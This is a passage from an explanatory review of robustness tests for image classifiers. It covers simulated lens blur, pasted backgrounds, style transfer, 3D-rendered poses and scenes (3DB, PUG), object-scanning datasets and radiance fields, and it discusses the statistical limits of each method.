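These drops in accuracy do not predict how a model would perform with a real camera. At the highest severity, astigmatism lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 65 points, but Müller and colleagues say that real lenses would blur a whole image less. A distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall might be affected as badly. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* found that many segmentation networks handle realistic lens blur well. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks differ and the amounts of blur probably do too.

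OpticsBench also simplifies the lens. It uses the same patch across the whole picture, although a real lens blurs the edges differently from the centre, and it applies only one or two aberrations at a time, although real lenses combine many. Ignoring depth matters less for car cameras, because the blur of a typical automotive lens stops changing with distance beyond several metres. A camera maker could remove much of the guesswork by measuring the aberrations of its own lenses and weighting the simulated ones to match.

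### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Fog and blur don't change what is in a scene. A tester can change the background by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another, but this also leaves rough edges and scraps of the old surroundings. A classifier might fail because of these flaws rather than the new background, which would make pasting a confounding shift.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with this by pasting objects onto new backgrounds in both conditions. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and made two altered versions of the test images. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a dog is pasted where another dog was. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a photograph of a random class. The table gives the accuracy of two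 classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 67.8% |

ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but it loses 13.9 of those points even when the new background suits the class. Only the remaining 6.0 come from replacing a suitable background with a random one, and comparing only the originals with Mixed-Rand would not separate the two effects. EfficientNet-B0 loses 11.9 points when a random background replaces a suitable one, about twice as many as ResNet-50, although the two classifiers are almost equally accurate on the originals.

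The control does not fully separate the effect of pasting from the effect of the background. The classes are so broad that an ostrich may be pasted onto a pond from a photograph of a duck, so some of the 13.9 points probably reflect a less suitable background rather than the pasting. The cut edges may also stand out more in Mixed-Rand, where the colours and lighting of the two photographs are less likely to agree. In that case, some of the 6.0 points come from pasting.

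Xiao and colleagues found other signs that classifiers use backgrounds. Models trained only on backgrounds, with the object removed, classified 40 to 50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers paired each object with the most misleading background they could find, a classifier named the background's class for 87.5% of objects. This worst-case figure doesn't measure how often such pairings occur.

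Removing an object from a photograph can still leave a clue to what it was. A model trained on objects against black correctly classified 23% of the background-only images, apparently because the size of the filled-in rectangle revealed the size of the missing object. The team filled the hole with strips of the surrounding picture and avoided learned fill-in programs, which might complete a flower by adding an insect, a risk that image generators share.

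Two recent papers use stricter controls. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs a Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image only if both have the same cut-out in the same place, as an ideal test would. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) also shows each cut-out on plain black, plain white and random noise with the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of natural scenes. If a model can't recognise the object even on these backgrounds, the problem may be the cut-out rather than any particular background.

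### Changing size and position

A tester can also move, turn or resize a cut-out object. For *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted 614 objects from 62 classes onto uncluttered nature photographs. They varied the size from 1 to 100% of the image area, the position over a grid of 441 points and the rotation in steps of 20 degrees, producing 611,608 images.

The tests showed differences between models that a single accuracy figure would hide. Of two versions of ResNet-50 that rescale their internal signals differently, one did better on small objects and the other on objects filling at least 40% of the picture. Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, kept more of their accuracy when objects were near the edges than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet scores. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which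 introduced the dataset, found that training on more images made models less sensitive to all three changes.

The edge result is hard to interpret because an object centred near the edge is partly outside the picture, and in the corners as little as a quarter of it may be visible. The team kept these images because removing them would have left almost none with objects near the edges. The transformers may therefore be better at recognising partial objects rather than at coping with unusual positions. Rotation is also limited, because a flat cut-out can be turned upside down, but showing the object's underside requires a 3D model.

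Yung and colleagues acknowledge that pasting could affect the results. They average over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and they compare models with each other instead of relying on absolute scores. Averaging removes the influence of any one background, but not an effect that all pasted images share. Comparing models helps only if pasting harms them about equally, and it may not, since EfficientNet-B0 lost two points more than ResNet-50 between the originals and Mixed-Same in the table above.

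### Style transfer

Some tests give up realism on purpose. Style transfer repaints a photograph with the colours and textures of another picture while leaving its layout recognisable. A common method, AdaIN, uses a network to turn both pictures into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where particular colours, edges and textures occur. For each map, with x for the photograph's values and s for the style picture's, it computes

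x′ = σ(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The photograph's map keeps its spatial pattern but takes on the average and spread of the style picture's map. A second network then turns the adjusted maps back into an image.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre et al., 2025) applied AdaIN to 12 collections of images, including animals, plants and human actions. Each collection has 20 classes and 20 styles, some taken from paintings and some from natural scenes, which gives 4,800 combinations of class and style in total. Waterbirds, a popular cut-and-paste dataset, has four combinations because it places water birds and land birds on water or land.

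Researchers make all these combinations to control misleading clues. They can train a model mostly on wild animals in warm colours and domestic animals in cool ones, then swap the colours to see whether the model classifies by animal or by colour. Collections of natural shifts, such as tissue slides from hospitals that stain them differently, don't allow this, because nobody can set how strongly the stain correlates with the disease. Mussard and colleagues would prefer natural variation and call style transfer a "subterfuge" for imitating it.

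They used the collection to compare training methods meant to stop models from relying on such clues. Simple balancing, which evens out common and rare combinations in training, remained competitive with more elaborate methods. But the methods' ranking changed as the number of combinations grew, a good reason to doubt conclusions drawn from Waterbirds alone.

That finding doesn't depend on the pictures looking real, since it concerns how the methods respond to the structure of the training data. But realism matters when choosing a method for a hospital. A new stain changes a slide's colours in a particular way, while a painting's style changes colour and texture together, so the method that ranks best on stylised animals may not rank best on slides.

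## How does 3D rendering test a vision model?

Rendering starts with a description of a 3D scene rather than with a photograph. A tester can tip a bus onto its side, change its surface or move the lamp above it, and the rendering program computes the image a camera would record.

### From a mesh to an image

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, treat the renderer as a function of the things that make up a scene:

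x = R(V, T, B, C, L)

Here x is the finished image, V the corner points of the object's mesh, T the colours and patterns on its surface, B the background, C the camera and L the lights. A shift changes one argument and keeps the other four fixed. To test the effect of a background, the tester compares the classifier's predictions on two images, R(V, T, B, C, L) and R(V, T, B′, C, L), which are called a counterfactual pair.

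The program first puts the object in position. Six numbers describe its pose: three angles (yaw turns a bus left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, roll tips it onto its side) and a movement t in three dimensions. Each corner point v moves to

v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + t

where each R is a matrix that rotates the point by one of the angles. The program then projects the scene onto the image. A point that lies a distance X to the side of the camera's line of sight and a distance d in front of the camera appears at a position proportional to X/d, so a bus twice as far away looks half as wide. Finally, the program finds the nearest surface at each pixel and works out its colour from the texture and the light that falls on it.

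### Choosing which scenes to render

Even one object can appear in far too many scenes to render them all. A grid search tries every combination of a fixed set of values for each factor. This works well for two or three factors, but ten values for each of the six pose numbers require a million images.

A random search draws the rendering settings at random from a range that the tester chooses. The share of correct answers estimates the classifier's average accuracy over that range. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of images, however many factors vary. With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. A random search can easily miss a rare failure, though, and its result depends on the chosen range.

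A worst-case search looks for failures directly. Alcorn and colleagues pick a wrong class t, such as "fireboat" for a fire truck, and search for the pose w that makes the classifier most confident in it:

w* = arg max f_t(R(w))

where f_t is the probability that the classifier gives to class t. The search starts from a promising random pose, works out which small movements would raise this probability, makes them and repeats.

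One way to find the useful movements is to try them. For each number wᵢ in the pose, the program renders the scene with the number slightly raised and slightly lowered, and compares the classifier's loss, which falls as f_t rises:

slope ≈ [loss(wᵢ + h/2) − loss(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

Alcorn and colleagues store each angle as a sine and a cosine, which makes nine numbers. Each step therefore takes 18 renderings, and a search of 100 steps takes 1,800.

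A differentiable renderer can compute all the slopes at once by working backwards from the classifier's output through the image to the pose. An ordinary renderer doesn't allow this, because it gives each pixel the colour of whichever triangle of the mesh covers it. If a triangle moves slightly, most pixels don't change and a few change abruptly, so the slope is either zero or undefined. The differentiable renderer in this study makes these abrupt changes gradual.

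In the team's comparison, a random search reached the chosen wrong class in 78% of attempts for the median pair of object and class. Finite differences, which tries small movements, reached it in 92%, and the differentiable renderer in only 32%. The 32% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, but the team did find the renderer's slopes surprisingly noisy. It was also several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer and produced poorer images. With so few numbers to adjust, the team had little reason to use it. Differentiable rendering is much more useful for changing a surface texture, which may have many thousands of adjustable pixels, because trying each one separately would take two renderings per pixel per step.

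The targets in this comparison were wrong classes that a random search had already found often, so the task was easy for all three methods. A successful worst-case search also doesn't measure how often a camera would capture the object in that pose.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of vehicles and street objects, one for each of 30 ImageNet classes, against a plain background. They first checked that Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, could recognise the renderings. On 36 ordinary views of each object, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs.

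They then chose all three angles and the position at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses. Across all 30 objects, it predicted 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. It was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 when it was right, but it made many errors with high confidence.

The contrast between 83% and 3% is strong evidence that the classifier depends on ordinary views. Buses seldom roll over, so the 3% doesn't show how accurate a car's camera would be on the road. It also reflects the object's size as well as its orientation, because the random poses included distant ones in which the object was small. Most of the correct answers came from poses near the camera, so a shorter range of distances would probably have given a higher accuracy.

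A second experiment tested each factor separately. For each object, the team took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and replaced one of the pose's numbers at a time with random values.

| Number changed | Errors after the change | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
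| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

All the figures are medians. Yaw does less damage than pitch or roll, as one would expect if photographers walk around vehicles but rarely see them from above or tipped on their sides. The small angles in the last column were measured from starting poses found by the random search, many of which were probably odd views that the classifier barely recognised. They therefore don't show that an 8° tilt would make it misclassify a bus seen squarely from the front.

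The team repeated the random search in bright, medium and dark light, and the median object's accuracy differed by at most 2.29 points. They reasonably concluded that lighting would not change the main result. But an accuracy of 3% has almost no room to fall, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much lighting matters in ordinary poses.

They also tested other models on the images that Inception-v3 had misclassified most confidently. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong, ResNet-50 99.4% and YOLOv3, an object detector, 75.5%. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong in another of their tests, so its 99.9% is little evidence that it shares a weakness with Inception-v3. The results for ResNet-50 are better evidence, because when it was wrong, it gave the same label as Inception-v3 27.7% of the time.

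Adding strange poses to the training data helped mainly with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network seems to have learned those particular meshes rather than, for example, how buses look from below. A developer who trains on the 3D models used in the test could therefore get an excellent score without much improvement on other objects.

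### Following up a suspicion

The search for strange poses needed its own software, whereas *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) provides a general tool that testers can reuse for different questions. The user supplies meshes and surroundings, lists what may vary and chooses a search method. The program renders the scenes in Blender, runs the model on them and records every setting alongside the model's output. It can also add ImageNet-C's corruptions to the renderings.

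The team used 3DB to study a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. They placed each object in 20 settings, at random angles, positions and sizes. Average accuracy was five times as high in "factory yard" as in "gray pier". Accuracy depended on the background much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

Some of the fivefold gap may come from the light on the object rather than the scenery behind it. 3DB uses panoramic images as surroundings, and these also light the object, so choosing a new one changes both B and L. A tester could check this by keeping the light from one panorama while changing the one shown behind the object.

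To save computing time, Leclerc and colleagues tested all 408 of their surroundings with only the coffee mug. ResNet-18 recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are usually found. In Xiao and colleagues' work on pasted objects, by contrast, classifiers did better with suitable backgrounds. Clutter probably explains the mug result, because accuracy tended to fall as the number of edges in the background rose. For example, when the mug was on a pavement with no traffic lights in the scene, the classifier's second most common answer was "traffic light".

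Leclerc and colleagues also replaced the surfaces of eight objects with seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile. The new surfaces cut ResNet-18's accuracy by 90 to 95% on images it had originally classified correctly. Style transfer can produce similar conflicts between shape and texture, but it repaints the whole picture, while this test changes only the object's surface. The study had no control with a new but plausible surface, such as a mug in a different glaze, so the drop alone doesn't show that animal skin is especially misleading. The wrong answers are more informative, because ResNet-18 usually chose a label that matched the skin better than the object's shape. The pitcher was an exception, which the model most often labelled "vase".

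3DB can record which part of an object's mesh appears at each pixel. The team used these records to calculate ResNet-18's accuracy on views in which each part of a mug was visible. The model was less accurate when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually hold coffee, so the team suspected that the empty interior was the problem. To test this, they wrote a control that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, then rendered each mixture from the same viewpoints.

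The model gave the mug the same label for every liquid in only 20.7% of views. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher took less than a day to go from suspecting that the liquid mattered to getting this result. Running the same test with real photographs would require refilling a mug at every viewpoint without moving it or the camera.

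The 20.7% measures how stable the label is, and a stable label can still be wrong. It also depends on how many liquids the team tried, since each extra mixture is another chance for the label to change. This mug was also hard to recognise even in an easy pose on a white background, where ResNet-18 identified it only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. A classifier's answer changes easily when its confidence is low, so the effect might have been smaller with a mug that it recognised well. There is still good evidence that the liquid affects the answer, because nothing else in the scene changed. Leclerc and colleagues later recreated some of 3DB's scenes in a real room to check its predictions, which helps test whether models respond to renderings as they do to photographs.

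### Every combination or one change at a time

3DB also found a failure that required two conditions at once. ResNet-18 generally recognised the orange well at a zoom of 2, but failed at that zoom in one sunlit mountain scene. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

Suppose that the dog classifier has these accuracies, again invented for illustration:

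| | Dog close to the camera | Dog far away |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 60% |
| Beach | 85% | 20% |

The beach costs 5 points when the dog is close and distance costs 30 points on grass. If the two effects simply added up, accuracy for a distant dog on a beach would be 55%. It is 20%, so the interaction is

20 − 85 − 60 + 90 = −35 points

A test that starts from a close dog on grass and changes one factor at a time measures the scores of 90, 85 and 60 but misses the 20, so the beach seems almost harmless. To find the interaction, a tester also has to render the distant dog on the beach.

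Researchers at Meta built a dataset of each kind for *PUG* (2023), using the Unreal Engine, a program made for video games. PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera directions:

70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images

Sixty-four graphics processors rendered the set in roughly an hour, each taking about a second per image. PUG: ImageNet contains 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. It varies one factor at a time, choosing from 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 7 light levels, 18 camera orientations and 18 object orientations. This takes only 88,328 images, or 122 per object. Rendering every combination would take 6.6 billion images and more than three years on the same 64 processors.

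With PUG: Animals, a tester can calculate the interaction between any of its factors, such as whether a grass texture does more harm on some backgrounds than on others. But its scope is slightly narrower than the number of images suggests, because it contains only 70 animals. Alcorn and colleagues' training experiment shows how much results can depend on the particular mesh.

PUG: ImageNet covers many more objects and shows the effect of each factor when the others are at their defaults. It can't show whether that effect would be the same if the other factors had different values. A random sample of combinations would have been a reasonable compromise. With the same 88,328 images, each pairing of a background with a size would occur about 197 times, enough to estimate how the two interact. However, most pairs of images that differ in only one factor would be lost, so a single failure would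 be harder to explain.

With every combination available, researchers can also choose which ones a model sees in training. Meta's team trained a ResNet-50 on animals against 50 of the backgrounds, and it reached about 80% accuracy on the other 14. With only 30 backgrounds in training, accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower.

They then showed the model a few of the animals on the held-out backgrounds. Surprisingly, it got worse at recognising the other animals on those backgrounds. The model may have learned to associate each background with the few animals that appeared on it. With textures, by contrast, seeing ten or more animals in every texture helped the model recognise the rest.

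Meta's researchers used PUG: ImageNet to test classifiers trained on photographs. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, averaged over all settings of each factor. Swin and the ViT are transformers. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabeled images, and CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions.

| | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
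|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

Swin is slightly less accurate than the ViT on photographs but much more accurate on every rendered factor. CLIP has the lowest accuracy on photographs, yet it beats ResNet-50 on every rendered factor except light. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on the renderings. This is weak evidence that none exists, because with the eleven models in their full table, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

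The table lists accuracies, not drops in accuracy, and has no score for the default scene. It therefore doesn't show how many of the missing points come from the light or the texture and how many from the switch to rendered images.

A third dataset, PUG: SPAR, tests models that connect images with text. Its tasks get harder, from naming the background to naming one animal, then two, and then saying where each one is. If a model fails a question about positions, the tester can check whether it recognised the animals. Most of the models tested, which dated from 2023 or earlier, could identify the backgrounds. But ten models scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, no better than guessing, when choosing between captions that placed a single animal on the left or on the right.

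Even this controlled dataset confounds colour with position, because in scenes with one blue and one red animal, the blue one is always on the left.

### A rendered test of newer models

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, Leinberger (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models, including DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The tests of single factors are small. Leinberger left out models that generate text or follow instructions because their results depend on the wording of the prompt.

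Leinberger took three meshes from each of 55 categories and rendered them in the Unreal Engine, changing one factor at a time. The large version of DINOv2 was the most accurate model overall, at 38.6%, just ahead of the large DINOv3 at 38.3%. Both have over 80% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. To get a label from these two models, Leinberger took a vote among the labelled ImageNet photographs most similar to each rendering.

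| | DINOv2 (large) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Default scene, seen from the front | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Seen from above | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Glass surface | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| Wooden surface | 41.9% | 6.3% |
| Living room | 38.8% | 7.5% |
| Red light | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Fog | 45.6% | 19.4% |

Strange viewpoints are evidently still a problem for newer models. DINOv2 loses more than half of its accuracy when the camera looks down from above, and DINOv3's accuracy falls almost as far, from 44.4% to 21.9%. But DINOv2 handles a wooden surface or red light much better than ResNet-50 does.

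Each setting has only 160 images, so one image changes the score by 0.6 points. The drop for the view from above is far too large to be chance, but DINOv2's gain in fog is only three images and could be chance. If the gain is real, it may come from the objects' distance from the camera. They stand close to it and fill up to 60% of the frame's height or width, so fog that thickens with distance would hide more of the background than of the object.

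A second set of renderings shows the objects in plain plastic of nine colours, with every combination of colour and viewpoint. Colour had little effect on DINOv2's accuracy, which ranged from 29.7% on white to 31.8% on red. Leinberger reports that DINOv2 scored 48.1% on objects with their original surfaces, and attributes the drop of about 17 points on the plastic versions to the loss of texture.

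The thesis's figures for separate viewpoints make this doubtful. From the front, DINOv2 scored 43.8% with the original surfaces and 45.2% with the plastic ones. Averaged over all five viewpoints, the scores were 32.6% and 32.9%. The 48.1% probably comes from front views alone, while the plastic scores include the much harder view from above. In that case, most of the 17-point difference comes from the change of viewpoint, and plain plastic lowers DINOv2's score very little.

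## Why does rendering need object scans, and what do they limit?

A rendering program can show only what its 3D description contains. It needs the shape of a mug's back to show the mug from behind, and a description of how the glaze reflects light to show it under a different lamp. A photograph supplies neither, because it shows one side under one light. A tester who wants to show a particular mug from other angles must therefore first obtain its 3D mesh and surface description. Drawing conclusions about mugs in general requires the same data for many mugs.

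### Artists, photographs and scanners

Artists make most of the 3D models on sale, building the shape by hand and then defining its colours and materials. They can model things that are too big to fit in a scanner or that won't stay still long enough to be scanned. The 70 animals in PUG: Animals, for example, include several dinosaurs and come from a single bundle in an online store, according to *PUG*. But an artist's model may be tidier than the real thing.

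There is some evidence that classifiers trained on the tidy shapes of computer-aided design (CAD) models are less accurate on real objects. *OmniObject3D* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ten CAD-trained classifiers that recognise objects from points on their surfaces instead of from images. They recognised 91 to 94% of other CAD models from the same collection, but only 39 to 50% of scanned real objects. The two collections contain different objects, so tidy shapes may not explain the whole drop.

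Photogrammetry computes an object's shape from ordinary photographs. Software finds the same surface point in several pictures, works out where each camera stood and locates the point where the lines of sight cross. The software needs visible detail to match, and a plain white mug has little. Casual footage often isn't good enough either. Wu and colleagues point out that only 20% of the 19,000 videos in CO3D, a collection of filmed objects, come with accurate 3D points obtained this way.

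Many scanners get around the lack of detail by projecting their own pattern onto the object.

### How a scan works, and where it fails

*Google Scanned Objects* (Downs, Francis and colleagues, 2022) describes a scanner that Google built for household goods. The object stands on a glass platform in a box with controlled lighting. A projector casts more than 200 patterns onto it while two cameras record where they land. Some patterns form a code in which each column of the projected image turns light and dark in its own order, so ten patterns can distinguish 1,024 columns. Finer stripes then locate each point to within a fraction of a pixel.

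Once the software has found the same spot in both camera images, it can calculate the distance to it. For two parallel cameras, the distance is

d = f · b / s

where b is the gap between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels and s is how far the spot shifts from one image to the other. With cameras 20 cm apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a spot 1 m away shifts by 400 pixels. An error of a single pixel moves the computed surface by 2.5 mm, which is why fractions of a pixel matter.

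The software joins neighbouring points into triangles to make a mesh of the visible side. A turntable rotates the object, the scanner repeats the process and the software fits the partial meshes together. A separate high-resolution camera supplies the colours. The scan takes ten minutes and produces about two million triangles, and later steps reduce that number. Because the platform is glass, the scanner can also record the object's base, which many similar scanners miss.

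Scanning works only if the cameras can see the stripes where the projector puts them. Chrome reflects them elsewhere, and clear glass lets them through. Downs and colleagues list near-white, shiny and transparent surfaces as difficult. Such objects rarely produced an invalid mesh, but some came out deformed. Deformed meshes are harder for a program to detect, so people had to check the results. The scanner also can't scan objects larger than about 50 cm, and it loses detail on very small ones.

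Software has trouble reconstructing the surfaces of thin and hollow shapes from pictures. Wu and colleagues found that forks, vases and dark pans were among the hardest objects. Soft and living things are difficult because the partial meshes fit together only if the object keeps its shape while it turns, which a dog won't do. Even a perfect scan of a sleeping dog would record only one posture, and an artist would have to add joints to make the model stand. Google's scans have no joints either, so a pair of scissors would stay in the position in which it was scanned.

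A simple scan can store a reflection as part of an object's surface color, an error that is invisible until the light changes. Suppose a steel kettle has a brightness of 0.3 under the scanner's lamp, and the lamp's reflection adds 0.6 at one spot. The scan stores 0.9 there. If the tester then halves the light and moves the lamp to the other side, that spot would have a brightness of 0.15 on the real kettle but 0.45 on the rendered one. The lighting test would therefore include a pale patch that the real kettle doesn't have.

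Leclerc and colleagues explain that photogrammetry can't model how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to store reflections as part of its colour, so they adjusted the roughness and reflectance of the scanned objects in 3DB by hand. This probably made the objects look better, but any finding about light on those surfaces depends partly on someone's visual judgement. Google's public scans store only matte colours, though the company used an internal version with corrected shiny and transparent materials for some robotics projects.

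### Which classes are missing

3DB's main experiments use 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and PUG: ImageNet includes 151. OmniObject3D shares 85 classes with ImageNet.

The missing classes are disproportionately animals. About 400 of ImageNet's classes are animals, including about 120 dog breeds. PUG: ImageNet has only 17 animal classes, with no dogs and a single "cat" class where ImageNet has several. PUG: Animals has no dogs either, so neither set can be used to test the dog classifier on images of dogs on a beach. An artist can model a dog, but modelling 120 recognisable breeds with convincing fur is much more work than modelling 120 pieces of furniture.

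Missing objects can distort the measured effect of a shift as well as the average accuracy. Suppose dim light lowers a classifier's accuracy by 5 points on matte objects and 20 points on shiny or transparent ones, and that 40% of the objects in a home are shiny or transparent. The true average drop is 11 points. A collection with only matte objects would show a drop of 5 points, and adding more matte objects wouldn't correct the error.

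Collections can also contain far more objects of some categories than others. Of the 1,030 models that Google released, 254 are shoes, two are hats and one is a camera. If a classifier recognises 40% of the shoes and 80% of everything else, its average over all the models is 70%. Weighting the 17 categories equally would give nearly 78%.

Photographing real objects also limits which ones a dataset can include. Barbu and colleagues had to leave living things and fixed objects out of ObjectNet, but they could include a wine glass or a crumpled shirt without any extra work.

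### When one mesh stands for a class

Rendering more images of the same mug makes the result more precise for that mug, but not for mugs in general. Write m for the number of meshes and n for the number of images of each. If the meshes are a random sample of the class, the typical error of the class's measured accuracy is

error = √( σ²/m + w²/(m·n) )

where σ is the spread in accuracy between objects and w is the spread between images of one object. Suppose a classifier recognises mugs 70% of the time on average, and that its accuracy on individual mugs typically differs from this by 15 points. Then w is about 43 points, and the errors are as follows.

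| Meshes | Images of each | Total images | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |

Twenty mugs with 50 images each give a far better estimate than one mug with 10,000 images. The same reasoning applies to a drop in accuracy, except that σ is then the spread of the drop across objects.

3DB's results suggest the spread can be large. In an easy pose on a white background, ResNet-18 recognised the 3D bowl model in 17.5% of renderings, compared with 84% of ImageNet's bowl photographs. It recognised the baseball model in 100% of renderings, compared with 66% of ImageNet's baseball photographs. The rendering or the bare background may explain some of these gaps, but with only one bowl, we can't tell whether that bowl is unusual or ResNet-18 recognises rendered bowls poorly in general.

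PUG: ImageNet averages 4.8 object models per class, so with the same spread, its score for a single class would typically be off by about 7 points. The average over all 724 models would typically be off by only about half a point, because independent errors largely cancel. These estimates account for chance in which models were chosen, but not for the absence of dogs or for similarities among models made by the same artist.

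### The main collections

The table lists some widely used collections. The figures for Amazon Berkeley Objects and YCB, a set of objects chosen for robot-grasping research, come from Downs and colleagues. Those for ShapeNet, a collection of CAD models, come from Wu and colleagues.

| Collection | Objects | Categories | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| YCB | 77 | 5 | Scans |
| Google Scanned Objects | 1,030 | 17 | Scans |
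| OmniObject3D | 6,000 | 190 | Scans |
| Amazon Berkeley Objects | about 8,000 | 98 | Textured CAD models |
| ShapeNet | 51,300 | 55 | CAD models from online collections |

A larger collection isn't necessarily more useful. ShapeNet is by far the largest of the five, but Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) decided against using it in *ViewFool* because its surfaces don't look realistic. Objaverse is larger still, with more than 800,000 models, mostly uploads to the website Sketchfab. Meta's researchers picked the models for PUG: ImageNet from Sketchfab by hand, but they say that the quality varies significantly.

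Scans take longer to collect. Wu and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to scan an apple or a toy and up to an hour for something large or floppy, such as a bed or a kite. They kept about 83% of their scans, so 6,000 finished objects would have taken roughly 7,200 scans and between 1,800 and 7,200 hours of scanning. They also took a bite out of about a tenth of the objects or cut them into pieces, which adds a little of the variety that scans usually lack.

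Portable scanners can capture large objects. Choi, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Object Scans*, paid 70 people to scan whatever they chose with portable consumer equipment. They collected more than 10,000 scans, including grand pianos and construction vehicles. Scan quality probably suffers, because consumer scanners of that time generally relied on depth cameras. Downs and colleagues say that meshes from such cameras can look mottled and irregular, especially along the object's outline, which a classifier may well use.

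Licences affect who can run a test and whether others can repeat it. Choi and colleagues put their scans in the public domain, and Google's licence allows any reuse that gives credit. PUG's images are for non-commercial use only, and the terms forbid using them for generative AI. Meta says that if an artist asks it to remove a 3D model, it will stop hosting the versions of the dataset that contain that model. Scores from before and after such a removal would come from different tests.

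### Radiance fields from photographs

Dong and colleagues tried to avoid meshes altogether. They photographed each object about 100 times with a phone and trained a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that stores the object as a kind of coloured mist. For any point in space and any viewing direction, the network gives a density τ and a colour c. To find the colour of a pixel, the program follows the line of sight through the mist and adds up what it meets:

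C = Σᵢ Tᵢ · (1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ)) · cᵢ, with Tᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ τⱼδⱼ)

Here δᵢ is the length of step i, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets through everything in front of that step. This is the same law as in depth-based fog, except that the density here varies from place to place. Training adjusts the network until its images match the photographs.

In a radiance field, colour depends on the viewing direction, so a highlight can move across a kettle as the camera moves. A mesh with matte colours can't reproduce this. But an ordinary radiance field doesn't separate the surface from the light that fell on it, so in terms of the rendering function R(V, T, B, C, L), the tester can change the camera freely but can't properly change the lamp or the material. A radiance field is therefore a good replacement for a scan when testing viewpoint, but not when testing lighting.

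ViewFool, the team's method, runs a worst-case search over viewpoints. Searching a reconstruction carries its own risk, because a view can mislead the classifier either through the object's real appearance or through a flaw in the reconstruction. To reduce this risk, the method looks for a whole region of misleading views instead of one. With p for the distribution of views and H(p) for its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, the method maximises

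average loss over p + λ · H(p)

A flaw in the reconstruction is unlikely to mislead the classifier from many angles at once.

To check the results, the team built radiance fields of 100 artist-made models and compared them with the originals from the same viewpoints. The table gives ResNet-50's error rate at the worst viewpoint found for each object.

| Camera movement allowed | Radiance field | Original model |
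|---|---|---|
| Shifting only | 67% | 46% |
| Rotation only | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 98% | 91% |

When the camera could only shift, at least 21 of the 67 failures disappeared on the original model, but with rotation, most failures remained. Radiance fields therefore seem reliable for finding large failures from unusual angles, but much less reliable for finding subtler ones.

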